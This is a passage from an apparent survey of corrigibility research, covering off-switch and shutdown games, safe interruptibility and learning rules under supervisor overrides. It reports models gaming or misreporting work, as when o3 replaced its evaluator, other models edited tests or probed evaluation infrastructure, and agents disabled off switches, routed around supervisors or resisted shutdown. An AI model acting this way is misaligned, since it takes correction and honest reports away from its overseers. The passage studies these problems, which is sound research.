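An agent that ignores future corrections when planning can't prepare for them. In the grid, it sets out to gather rocks and changes course only after it meets the user. Everitt and colleagues describe another design, counterfactual reward, that lets an agent anticipate a correction without gaining anything by influencing it.

The designers first choose a simple policy, π_safe, that they trust not to interfere with the reward function. The agent then predicts Θ̃ₜ, the reward function that would be in force at time t if π_safe had chosen all the actions, and maximises

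Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θ̃ₜ).

The agent is scored on the real states its actions bring about, but the reward function comes from the imagined history. The agent can't change what would have happened under π_safe, so tampering with the real reward function doesn't raise its score.

In the grid, π_safe might walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the resulting reward function would reward diamonds and penalise rocks. It therefore scores gathering the diamond at 10, gathering everything at −10 and gathering the rocks at −20, and heads for the diamond from the start.

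Under the same assumptions, the agent would influence the real reward function only to make it a better source of information about the imagined one. This is usually desirable because it encourages the agent to find out what the user wants. But it might also lead the agent to get this information in unwelcome ways, such as interrogating the user.

The design also needs an accurate prediction of what people would have done. Suppose the news assistant's π_safe shows readers the front page of a newspaper. The assistant would then use the click counter that the engineers would have written after weeks of front pages. If the real assistant showed satire that readers mistook for news, the engineers might stop counting those clicks. Because front pages contain no satire, the assistant could conclude that the engineers would never have made this change, and ignore it. The method that protects the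 reward function from the assistant's influence would then also discard a correction that the assistant's behaviour made necessary.

Everitt and colleagues propose combining the two designs. The agent would use counterfactual reward but ignore future changes to the method that computes it, just as the correctable agent in the grid ignores future changes to its reward function. If the predictions caused trouble, the user could replace the method with one that returned the current reward function, and the agent would have no reason to prevent this. An agent could instead learn the intended goal directly, as in a cooperative game with a human, but designers would then have to specify how the human's behaviour reflects that goal. With counterfactual reward, the agent can learn from experience how people update the reward function.

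### Language models that alter their own tests

Language models that write code sometimes have access to the tests that score them, so engineers can observe whether the models change those tests. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, describes a case in which OpenAI's o3 model replaced the program that evaluated its code with a stand-in that always reported success. It then submitted a trivial solution to each problem and scored an accuracy of 1.0. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks, and may have missed some cases. On one task from another collection, RE-Bench, o3 reward hacked at some point in every run.

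Rates can be higher in training. *LEGO-RL* (2026), on a system for training coding agents by reinforcement learning, reports that agents edited test files in 2.4% to 19.4% of cases before the developers added defences. The developers now withhold the tests until grading and reverse any edits to the test files. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a stress test that comes even closer to the formal model, in which researchers gave a model permission to change its own evaluator. The model replaced the checks in the test function with print statements, so the test always passed.

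These models most resemble the standard formal agent, which scores each step by whatever function is in force at that step. Editing a test raises the score only under the edited test. An agent that judged its plans by the original test would gain nothing from the edit, whether or not it treated its later versions as itself. The models are less like the hedonistic chess player, which changes what it will pursue from then on, because a model that edits a test file during an evaluation changes its score but keeps the same weights. During training, however, a false pass can reinforce the habit of editing tests and so shape the later policy.

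In many reported cases of cheating, a model reads the scoring function or the answer without changing the function, so the cheating doesn't count as reward-function tampering in the formal sense. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR's estimate of how long a task, measured in human working time, the model could complete half the time was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) observed similar behaviour in coding models, which searched for leaked solutions.

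One effective defence is to prevent the agent from modifying the grader. *OWE-Bench* (2026) tested 14 models on long engineering tasks and found attempts to raise the score without doing the intended work in 38 of 2,912 trials, or 1.3%. Attempts to tamper with the grader never raised a score, because the final check ran from a separate, clean copy of the code. In the formal model, this keeps Θₜ the same at every step, so the current and original reward functions give the same total. It also removes the path from the agent's action through the reward function to its reward.

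Some models tried anyway. One, Inkling, tried to hide edits outside the permitted folders by editing the program that collected its changes. An influence diagram of the benchmark would correctly show that this could not increase the model's reward. But the diagram would not predict the attempt, because the model learned its policy in earlier training and may not have known that the grader was protected. Everitt and colleagues also do not expect isolation to work indefinitely, since a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They would rather remove the incentive to tamper from the agent's objective.

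The formal analysis gives some reason to expect more capable agents to tamper more, because they are better at finding and using opportunities to do so, but the evidence so far is mixed. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tasks, but that more capable models did not consistently try more often. AISI concludes that the details of training matter substantially. Its definition of cheating is much broader than altering a grader, but it includes a case in which a model, given a task that a configuration error had made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure.

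Tampering can last longer in systems that rewrite the software around a model, such as its tools and checking routines. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) warns that later versions inherit these changes, so violations can accumulate across rounds of improvement. This is closer to the formal model than a single edited test is, because the reward function at one step depends on what the agent did to it at earlier steps. An audit that checked only whether the latest version cheated on its latest task could miss an earlier version's changes.

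These measurements don't show why a model seeks a high score. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a terminal reward-seeker, which values the grader's approval for its own sake, from an instrumental one, which seeks approval to protect some other objective, such as by avoiding modification. The terminal type resembles the standard agent, while the instrumental type resembles the realistic agent because it expects a change in its goal to alter what its later versions do. Both try to satisfy the grader while it has power over them. A test that made the model choose between a higher score and keeping its current goal would distinguish them better, because only the terminal type should choose the score.

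## Whether an override changes the action or the world

A supervisor can correct an agent without changing its reward function, by overriding its actions. The agent then learns from a result that its own choice did not produce. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. On half of its trips outside it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it receives nothing. If the robot treats the shutdowns as part of its task, a trip outside is worth only 0.5 on average, and it learns to stay in and sort boxes, even though its designers wanted it to go out.

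### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong avoid this by counting the interruption as part of the agent, not part of its environment. For as long as the interruption lasts, the supervisor replaces the robot's policy π with an interruption policy π_INT, such as one that stands still. Let I(s) be 1 in states where the supervisor calls for an interruption and 0 elsewhere, and let θ be the probability that a call takes effect. The robot then takes action a in state s with probability

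θ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s).

A policy is safely interruptible if, as learning continues, it comes to choose the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning has this property. Sarsa lacks it but gains it with a small change to its update rule. They also prove a weaker version for an idealised agent that can learn in any deterministic computable environment, which they offer as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent must resist being shut down.

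These guarantees hold only in the limit of endless learning, and they assume that the reward function is correct. They also require θ to stay below 1 and approach it gradually, because an agent that is always interrupted in some situation never finds out what its own choice would have led to. One schedule that meets the proof's conditions for Q-learning, θ = 1 − 1/log t, would still leave about 7% of calls without effect after a million steps, which is a high failure rate if the calls are meant to keep a robot away from a cliff.

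Orseau and Armstrong don't know whether every algorithm can easily be made safely interruptible, and name policy search, which adjusts a policy directly, as an unclear case. They also have no solution for scheduled interruptions. A robot that will be switched off at 2 a.m. every night should prepare for the shutdown, but a safely interruptible robot acts as though it will never happen.

### Actions that someone else can modify

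Langlois and Everitt generalise this framework with the modified-action MDP. It adds to an ordinary MDP the probability P_A(a | π, s) that the system executes action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. This probability can depend on the whole policy, so the model covers a supervisor who blocks certain actions, a supervisor who inspects a neural network before letting it act, and a robot with a faulty motor.

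An optimal policy in this model earns the most reward with the overrides in place. Many learning algorithms find a different policy. Q-learning, for example, looks for values that satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max_a′ Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the state that follows when the system executes a in s. The term P_A does not appear. The equation is therefore the same as in an MDP with no supervisor, and so is its solution. Q-learning converges to the policy that would be optimal without overrides, even though overrides occur throughout its training data. This works because each update changes the value of the executed action, and the reward and next state depend only on that action. The proof requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state, which a strict supervisor may prevent.

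Sarsa uses the value of one particular next action instead of the maximum. Langlois and Everitt point out that this is ambiguous when a supervisor may replace that action. Their "virtual" Sarsa draws the next action from the agent's own policy and converges to the same policy as Q-learning. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the action that the system executes:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)], with a′ drawn from P_A(· | π, s′).

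The value of moving to a state now includes the chance of an override there. But the agent still picks its current action as though that action won't be overridden. In some environments no policy satisfies both conditions, though empirical Sarsa converges if such a policy exists.

Reward maximisation compares whole policies by the reward they receive, so it takes every override into account. Evolution strategies, for example, test many variations of a policy and move towards those that score best, without using any knowledge of how the environment works.

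An agent can evade overrides by changing its situation, for instance by hiding from the supervisor or disabling a switch. It can also evade them by adopting a policy that looks acceptable on inspection. Reward maximisation can encourage both kinds of evasion, empirical Sarsa can encourage only the first, and Q-learning and virtual Sarsa encourage neither.

### A detour around the supervisor

Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points when it reaches its destination, with a discount factor of 0.9. The direct route takes two moves. After the first, the robot reaches a crossing, where a supervisor replaces "go" with "stop" half the time. A stop ends the trip with no points. A detour takes four moves and avoids the supervisor.

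All the value-based learners agree about the crossing, where "go" is worth 10 and "stop" is worth 0. When the supervisor intervenes, the learner updates its value for "stop", so the failed trip does not count against "go". The learners differ in how they carry these values back to the start. For Q-learning, the direct route is worth

0.9 × max(10, 0) = 9.

For empirical Sarsa, it is worth

0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) = 4.5.

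Both value the detour at 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. The table ignores the random moves that learners make to explore.

| Learning method | Value of direct route | Value of detour | Route learned | Average discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning or virtual Sarsa | 9 | 7.29 | Direct | 4.5 |
| Empirical Sarsa or reward maximisation | 4.5 | 7.29 | Detour | 7.29 |

The robot that takes the detour earns more, but the supervisor can no longer stop it. With empirical Sarsa, the robot switches to the detour once the supervisor stops more than 19% of trips, since 9 × (1 − 0.19) = 7.29. With Q-learning, it keeps taking the direct route however often the supervisor intervenes, as long as it sometimes gets through and can learn what "go" is worth. The Q-learning robot overestimates its reward by a factor of two, and this error keeps it on the route where the supervisor can stop it. Similarly, an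 agent that ignores future changes to its reward function has no reason to avoid correction.

### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms in two small grid environments that other researchers had designed. In the first, the agent has to reach a goal, and on the way it passes a square where a supervisor has a 50% chance of stopping it permanently. The agent can prevent this by first stepping on a button that disables the off switch. In the second, a bottle of whisky stands on the direct path to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but from then on a random action replaces the agent's choice 90% of the time. Langlois and Everitt shrank this grid and biased the random actions away from the goal.

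| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

The main text reports 15 runs per algorithm and 100 million training steps, while an appendix reports 10 runs of 10 million steps, with the same final policies in every run. Virtual Sarsa was less stable than this agreement suggests. In the off-switch environment, individual runs moved back and forth between strategies during training, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate.

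None of the algorithms did what a designer would want in both environments. The whisky does harm by replacing the agent's later actions, which is also how the supervisor stops the agent. An algorithm that ignores replaced actions therefore leaves the off switch alone but can't learn that the whisky is harmful, while one that takes them into account avoids the whisky but disables the switch.

Whether a method is on-policy or off-policy doesn't predict whether it ignores overrides, though earlier researchers suspected it did. On-policy methods learn the value of the policy they are following, while off-policy methods such as Q-learning can learn about a different one. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores overrides.

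In the paper's third environment, evolution strategies produced a policy that behaved well when the supervisor checked it in simulation but exploited a flaw in the real task. Q-learning's policy misbehaved in both, and the supervisor caught it.

### Moving an intervention into the world

Designers can get the right behaviour in both grids by choosing which interventions the learner treats as modified actions and which it treats as part of the world. They do this by setting which action the learner records. If it records the action it selected rather than the one the system executed, the replacement becomes part of how the world responds to that selection, and Q-learning takes it into account. If designers have the learner record the selected action for the whisky but the executed action for the off switch, Q-learning avoids the whisky and leaves the switch alone.

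If the delivery robot records "go" even when the supervisor makes it stop, "go" at the crossing has an average value of 5 instead of 10. Q-learning then values the direct route at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the robot takes the detour, even though the supervisor, the building and the algorithm have not changed. The equivalent design choice for the news assistant may involve only one column in the training log, which credits the reader's clicks either to the article the assistant picked or to the one the supervisor sent instead.

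Formally, the designer folds the override into a new transition function,

P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b P_A(b | a, s) P(s′ | s, b),

where a is the selected action and b the executed one, and averages the rewards in the same way. This is possible only if the override depends on nothing except the current state and what the policy selects there. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) uses a version of this construction for an automatic filter that replaces unsafe actions. It calls the result a filtered MDP, in which the agent acts without needing to know about the filter. The construction fails for a supervisor who reads the network's internal activations or simulates how the policy would behave elsewhere. Two policies could select the same action in the same state and still get different treatment, so the state and action no longer determine what happens next.

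Moving an override across the boundary does not always change what the agent tries to achieve. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training with a filter that replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. The filter is either part of the environment or the last stage of the policy, in which case training adjusts the policy through it. The paper proves that the best achievable reward is the same in both cases. For one group of algorithms with randomised policies, the individual training updates are also identical.

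With deterministic policies, training can differ depending on where the filter is placed, because the filter maps many unsafe actions to the same safe one. If the filter is in the environment, all those actions have the same value, so the learner can't tell which direction leads back to safety. If the filter is in the policy, the training signal in that direction vanishes as it passes through the filter. Both problems hinder learning, but the goal in each case is still to maximise reward with the filter in place. Q-learning on executed actions instead computes values as though there were no filter.

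When the filter is in the environment, a common remedy is to penalise the agent in proportion to how much the filter changes its action. Markgraf and colleagues find that such remedies help. The penalty only encourages safer actions when the agent can't escape the filter, but with a human supervisor it would also encourage the agent to stay where the supervisor can't see it.

Retraining a system with a different rate of overrides shows whether it treats an override as a change to its action or to the world. Kenton and colleagues redraw the modified-action MDP as a mechanised causal graph with an arrow from the override rule to the agent's policy, because ignoring the rule is generally suboptimal. A Q-learner that records executed actions ignores the rule, so its graph would not contain this arrow.

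### What policy gradients do with an override

Reinforcement learning for language models relies heavily on policy-gradient methods. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents a basic version, REINFORCE, as an important component of modern methods. Langlois and Everitt don't cover REINFORCE in their convergence results, but they tested it in an extra environment with three options worth 1, 0 and −1, where an override made each option less likely the more the policy favoured it. REINFORCE averaged −0.54, compared with −0.46 for Q-learning and 0.55 for evolution strategies. Langlois and Everitt say that REINFORCE can be shown to behave differently from all the other algorithms they analyse, and leave an exact account to future work.

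Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control*, supply part of that account for overrides that depend only on the state. Let g(s) be 1 if the supervisor takes over in state s and 0 otherwise. The executed action then has probability

g(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − g(s)) π(a | s).

When g(s) is 1, this expression doesn't depend on the agent's parameters, so its gradient is zero and the agent learns nothing from that step. Ma and colleagues therefore describe the override as a mask on learning. They warn that the policy may remain unreliable in the states where supervisors intervene most, since it gets no training there.

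The mask covers only the steps the supervisor takes over. If training credits earlier choices with the eventual reward, as REINFORCE does, the override still affects the credit those choices receive. The delivery robot's first move would be credited with an average of 4.5 for the direct route and 7.29 for the detour, so a policy gradient would favour the detour, as empirical Sarsa does. This reasoning doesn't apply to overrides that respond to the policy itself, like the one in the three-option test.

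It is still unclear which of Langlois and Everitt's objectives language model training most resembles. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that a popular family of methods can be interpreted as off-policy. But virtual Sarsa shows that whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy doesn't determine how it responds to overrides.

### Cut-off answers and shutdown

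The closest parallel in language-model training is the limit on the length of an answer. When an answer exceeds the limit, the system cuts it off, usually before the model has reached a result. *DAPO* (2025), on a system for training reasoning models, describes two ways to handle this. Developers can penalise the cut-off answer, which is the system's default, or mask it so that it has no effect on training.

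The choice changes what models learn. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training runs in which a limit of about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) initially cut off around 40% of answers. Cut-off answers scored zero even if they would have been correct, so training favoured shorter answers. Masking the cut-off answers reduced this shortening. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that coding models' answers grew faster and ended up closer to the limit when developers masked more of the cut-off ones. Neither option is always better for performance. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that masking helped stabilise training, but that penalising cut-off answers worked better in a later stage with a limit of 32,000 tokens.

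Counting the interruption thus teaches a model to avoid it, and masking weakens that effect. A length limit is only loosely comparable to a supervisor, because it is a fixed rule that the model can't disable or hide from. Masking a whole answer also differs from Q-learning, which still learns from the steps before an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce its own bias. For example, if a supervisor stopped only trips heading for a collision, discarding them would make a dangerous route look safe.

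Some recent tests of "interruptible" language models measure how well the models handle interruptions. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) tests how well models cope when they run out of time or receive new information partway through a problem, and *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests how well web agents cope when users revise their requests. A model could do well on both tests and still have learned to avoid interruptions.

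In one shutdown test that *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses, models working through a series of questions learned that their next request for a question would trigger a shutdown script. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* concludes that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but notes that the results for most of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Because such tests examine finished models, they don't show whether the resistance comes from training.

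*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers build override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent can't tamper with them. This would protect the off switch in the grid, because the agent couldn't reach the button. But it would not keep the delivery robot on the direct route, because that robot never interferes with the supervisor. Whether it takes the detour depends on how its learning rule counts the times it was stopped.

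## Whether the human supervisor is a player or part of the environment

The supervisor at the delivery robot's crossing stops half of all trips, whether or not they are harmful, so a robot that takes the stops into account has reason to avoid her. If she stopped only harmful trips, a robot that shared her goals would benefit from going where she could stop it. A model can represent this difference only if it connects her decisions to what she knows and values.

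### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyses a single-round game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action that has utility U for the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act without consulting the human, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The game is a simple case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, so the robot's goal is to maximise the human's utility.

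Acting is worth E[U]. A rational human allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. If U is 3 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4, the values are

acting: 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1.0

waiting: 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8.

Waiting is better by 0.8 because the human blocks the bad outcome and allows the good one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

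People make mistakes, however. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × 3(1 − e) − 0.4 × 2e = 1.8 − 2.6e,

so the robot does better by acting once e exceeds 0.8/2.6, or about 31%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a subtler model, in which the human errs less often when more is at stake. She allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means noisier choices. With β = 2, waiting is worth 1.26 and the robot waits. With β = 5, it is worth 0.84 and the robot acts. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

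The robot tolerates less human error as it becomes more confident that the action is good.

| Robot's probability that U is 3 | Acting | Waiting for a rational human | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 31% |
| 0.9 | 2.50 | 2.70 | 7% |
| 0.99 | 2.95 | 2.97 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0% |

Sometimes a designer would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. But this also means that a robot can become less willing to wait as it learns. Designers could keep the robot artificially uncertain, but that would make it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

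The game also assumes that asking the human doesn't reduce utility. If the delay reduced it by more than 0.8, the robot would act without asking, even if the human were perfectly rational. The game further assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself.

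### The human as a fixed process

The same game can be written as a POMDP. U becomes part of the hidden state, and "wait" becomes an action whose result depends on U. If the human errs with probability e, the environment allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. The value of waiting is still 1.8 − 2.6e, although the model now has only one decision-maker.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the incentive to wait disappears if the modeller treats the human "as an ordinary part of the environment". They mean a chance node that ignores U and allows the action with a fixed probability p. Waiting is then worth pE[U], which is never more than the value of the better alternative, acting or switching off.

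| Model of the human's response | Value of waiting | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rational player | 1.8 | Wait |
| Fixed process that allows good actions and stops bad ones | 1.8 | Wait |
| Fixed process that does the same but errs 10% of the time | 1.54 | Wait |
| Fixed process that allows 60% of actions, whatever U is | 0.6 | Act |

The rational human and the process in the last row press the switch equally often, but only the human's choices carry information about U. The robot's choice in this example therefore depends on whether the model has an arrow from U to the human's response, not on whether it labels the human a player.

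A POMDP can include that arrow and can let the human's response depend on what the robot does. But in an ordinary POMDP, the response can't depend on the robot's policy, which includes what the robot would have done in other situations.

### What a request for permission reveals

The human in the off-switch game knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its File Deletion Game, a human wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the robot knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code gives a payoff of 0.

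| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits, the human has to decide from the version alone. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0 and +2 on version 2.0, so she stops it on 1.0 and allows it on 2.0. The expected payoff is 1. The robot can do better by running legacy code without asking and waiting only when the code is modern. This gives

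(3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75,

which is the best the pair can achieve. The robot shares the human's goal and she is perfectly rational, yet it bypasses her half the time.

A POMDP with the human's rule built in would give the same answer, because she stops the code on 1.0 and allows it on 2.0 in both models. The models give different answers if the engineers change the robot so that it runs modern code at once and asks only about legacy code. A human who knows this can infer from the request that the code is legacy, so she now allows it on 1.0 and stops it on 2.0, reversing her earlier choices even though she sees the same version and the same request. The expected payoff of the new policy is 0.75, but a POMDP with her old rule still built in would give −0.25 and wrongly rank the policy below switching the robot off.

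Garber and colleagues prove that if the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows, the robot always waits under some optimal pair of policies. If the robot knows everything relevant that she knows, it never needs to wait. Between these extremes, giving her more information can make the robot wait less. In a variant with three versions, the robot asks about both types of code when she sees only the first digit of the version number. Showing her the full number raises the expected payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the robot then stops asking about one type.

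Communication has similarly mixed effects. If the robot can tell the human which code it has, it can always wait and let her run the code only when it works, which gives an expected payoff of 2. But when the robot has too few messages to report everything it sees, adding one more can change its best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting.

These results assume that the human understands the robot's policy. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores what a request implies, an assumption they think may be more realistic. Giving this human better information can lower the payoff, so the robot may have a reason to keep her less informed.

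Garber and colleagues argue that it matters if the robot bypasses the human, even when doing so raises the payoff the two share, because a payoff function may not capture everything she cares about. They leave open how often examples like theirs arise in practice.

### When the robot's model of the human is wrong

Uncertainty gives a robot a reason to wait for the human only if its prior includes the possibility that acting is harmful. Suppose U is 3 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4, but the robot's prior rules out −2. The human errs 10% of the time. The robot values acting at 3 and waiting at 2.7, so it acts. The true expected value is 1.0 for acting and 1.54 for waiting. If the human objects, the robot will conclude that she has made a mistake.

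Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how much harm such an error can do. A robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which value is correct and advises the robot. In 10% of cases, a programming error flips a sign in the robot's reward function, so that −50 becomes +54. The faulty robot then prefers the risky option whatever the human advises, because both values it considers possible are above 1. In half of these cases, or 5% of the total, it causes a loss of 50. This contributes −2.5 to the expected value, which outweighs the gains from all the other cases.

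Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey. Such a robot treats a shutdown order only as evidence about which of the two values is correct, and the faulty robot likes both. If the designers hard-code obedience, the human can order the safe option and shut the robot down if it heads for the risky one. The expected value is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the robot can go around the place where the switch works, the faulty version will, and the expected value is negative again.

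Carey also tries giving the robot as much reward for being shut down as it would otherwise have expected. This works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly increases that reward. Carey adds that a wrong prior can cause the same problems as a sign error, and recommends a small shutdown module whose code engineers can verify separately.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue the opposite, that robots should sometimes disobey. In their model, a human gives orders, and the robot infers her preferences from them and decides whether to comply. The human is a fixed process whose orders depend on her preferences and the situation. They prove that unless the human is perfectly rational, the best robot sometimes disobeys, because it can learn what she wants well enough to improve on some of her orders.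 For example, a car should let its owner take over in the snow but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

This advantage depends on the robot's model of the human's preferences. In simulations, a robot whose model left out features the human cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it should have, but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest erring toward a model that is too complex rather than too simple.

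They also propose a test for missing features, in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks how often its model, given only one order, would have recommended complying. If the rate is too low, the robot keeps obeying. Carey objects that a faulty robot can pass this kind of test. If its model treats a good action and a bad one as the same, it will predict the human's orders perfectly and still carry out the bad action every time. If the good action is shutting down, the robot can ignore shutdown orders forever.

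### Shutdown games

The off-switch game treats disobedience as a single choice, but a system can also influence whether the human asks it to stop. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that maximises the time a user spends talking to it. The chatbot can steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to shut down, or open a new chat window after being told to stop.

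Their influence diagram follows the path

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U.

D₁ is what the system does before the human makes a request, H is that request, D₂ is the system's response, S is whether the system and any subagents it has created shut down, and U is the human's utility. Carey's later thesis calls such models shutdown games. H is a chance node rather than a decision, so the human can follow any rule, rational or not. The arrow from D₁ to H lets the system influence her request without making her a second player.

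Carey and Everitt give three conditions under which the system will not harm the human on average:

- The system is obedient, meaning that it would certainly shut down if the human asked it to.
- The human is vigilant, meaning that she asks for shutdown whenever, given what she can observe, letting the system continue has a lower expected utility than stopping it.
- The system is cautious, meaning that shutting it down has an expected utility of at least 0, the neutral level.

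In the proof, a vigilant human asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and an obedient system complies. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The outcome is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down is not harmful.

The earlier example of an action worth 3 or −2 shows why vigilance matters if the robot earns a point whenever the action goes ahead. With a rational human, the robot earns 0.6 on average and her utility averages 1.8. If flattery can persuade her to allow every action, even when she can see the harm, the robot earns 1 and her average utility falls to 1.0. The robot still asks permission every time, but she is no better off than if it never asked. A model that fixed her error rate in advance would rule out any incentive to flatter her.

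An obedient system that is not cautious could make itself indispensable. A vigilant human who would lose 4 by leaving it on and 5 by shutting it down would leave it on and still lose 4.

Although the human is a chance node in this model, her vigilance depends on the system's policy. A human who approves anything the robot labels "routine" is vigilant as long as the robot uses the label only for harmless actions. If engineers retrain the robot and it starts to label harmful actions "routine" too, she may no longer be vigilant, even though her rule hasn't changed. Carey and Everitt therefore describe control as a joint property of a system and a particular human.

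The guarantee is modest. A system that always shuts down meets the conditions if shutting down does no harm. The conditions also allow some manipulation, as long as the system does enough good to offset it. For example, it might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

### Formal work since 2025

Recent papers on corrigibility differ over whether an agent's deference should depend on its model of the human. A corrigible agent accepts correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people responsible for it. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, rewards deference directly. The agent has five utilities, for deference, keeping the off switch working, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself, weighted to prioritize the earlier ones. It gains a point for waiting and loses one for acting or switching itself off.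 Nayebi proves that in the single-round game, such an agent always waits, whatever each side knows and however irrational the human is.

This makes the decision to wait independent of how the designer models the human, but the agent then waits even when acting would be better. In the File Deletion Game without messages, an agent that always waits gets a payoff of 1 instead of 1.75. It would also wait for the toddler. Nayebi shows that corrigibility alone doesn't guarantee a good outcome, and relies on Carey and Everitt's vigilance and caution conditions to guarantee one.

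Nayebi also proves that no single reward function can secure every standard criterion of corrigibility in all POMDPs that contain a shutdown action, an action that overwrites future rewards with a larger constant, and harmful states that still earn reward. The five weighted utilities in the positive result also add up to one number, but the single-round game contains no action that overwrites it, so that result doesn't show how to overcome this obstacle.

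An extension to many rounds bounds the probability of failure, but only if the agent heavily discounts future rewards. Nayebi requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where B bounds the reward in a round and γ is the discount factor. One margin can't be larger than the weight on low impact, which is less than B/4. Together these conditions require γ to be below 1/9, so the agent must value a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now. If someone tampers with the agent, no general procedure can decide whether it will ever violate corrigibility, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

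*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) changes the agent's goal so that the agent gains nothing by avoiding updates to that goal. Each action comes in two versions, one that accepts updates and one that refuses them. For either version, the agent receives a reward equal to the long-term value it would expect if it took the action and refused updates at no cost. The accepting version also receives a small bonus δ. The agent maximises only its immediate reward.

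Suppose the supervisor at the crossing wants to update the delivery robot's goal instead of stopping the robot. If the robot refuses updates, the direct route is worth 9 and the detour 7.29. If δ is 0.1, going past the supervisor and accepting the update earns 9.1, while the detour earns at most 7.39, so the robot takes the direct route. The Q-learning robot took the direct route too, because it ignored overrides.

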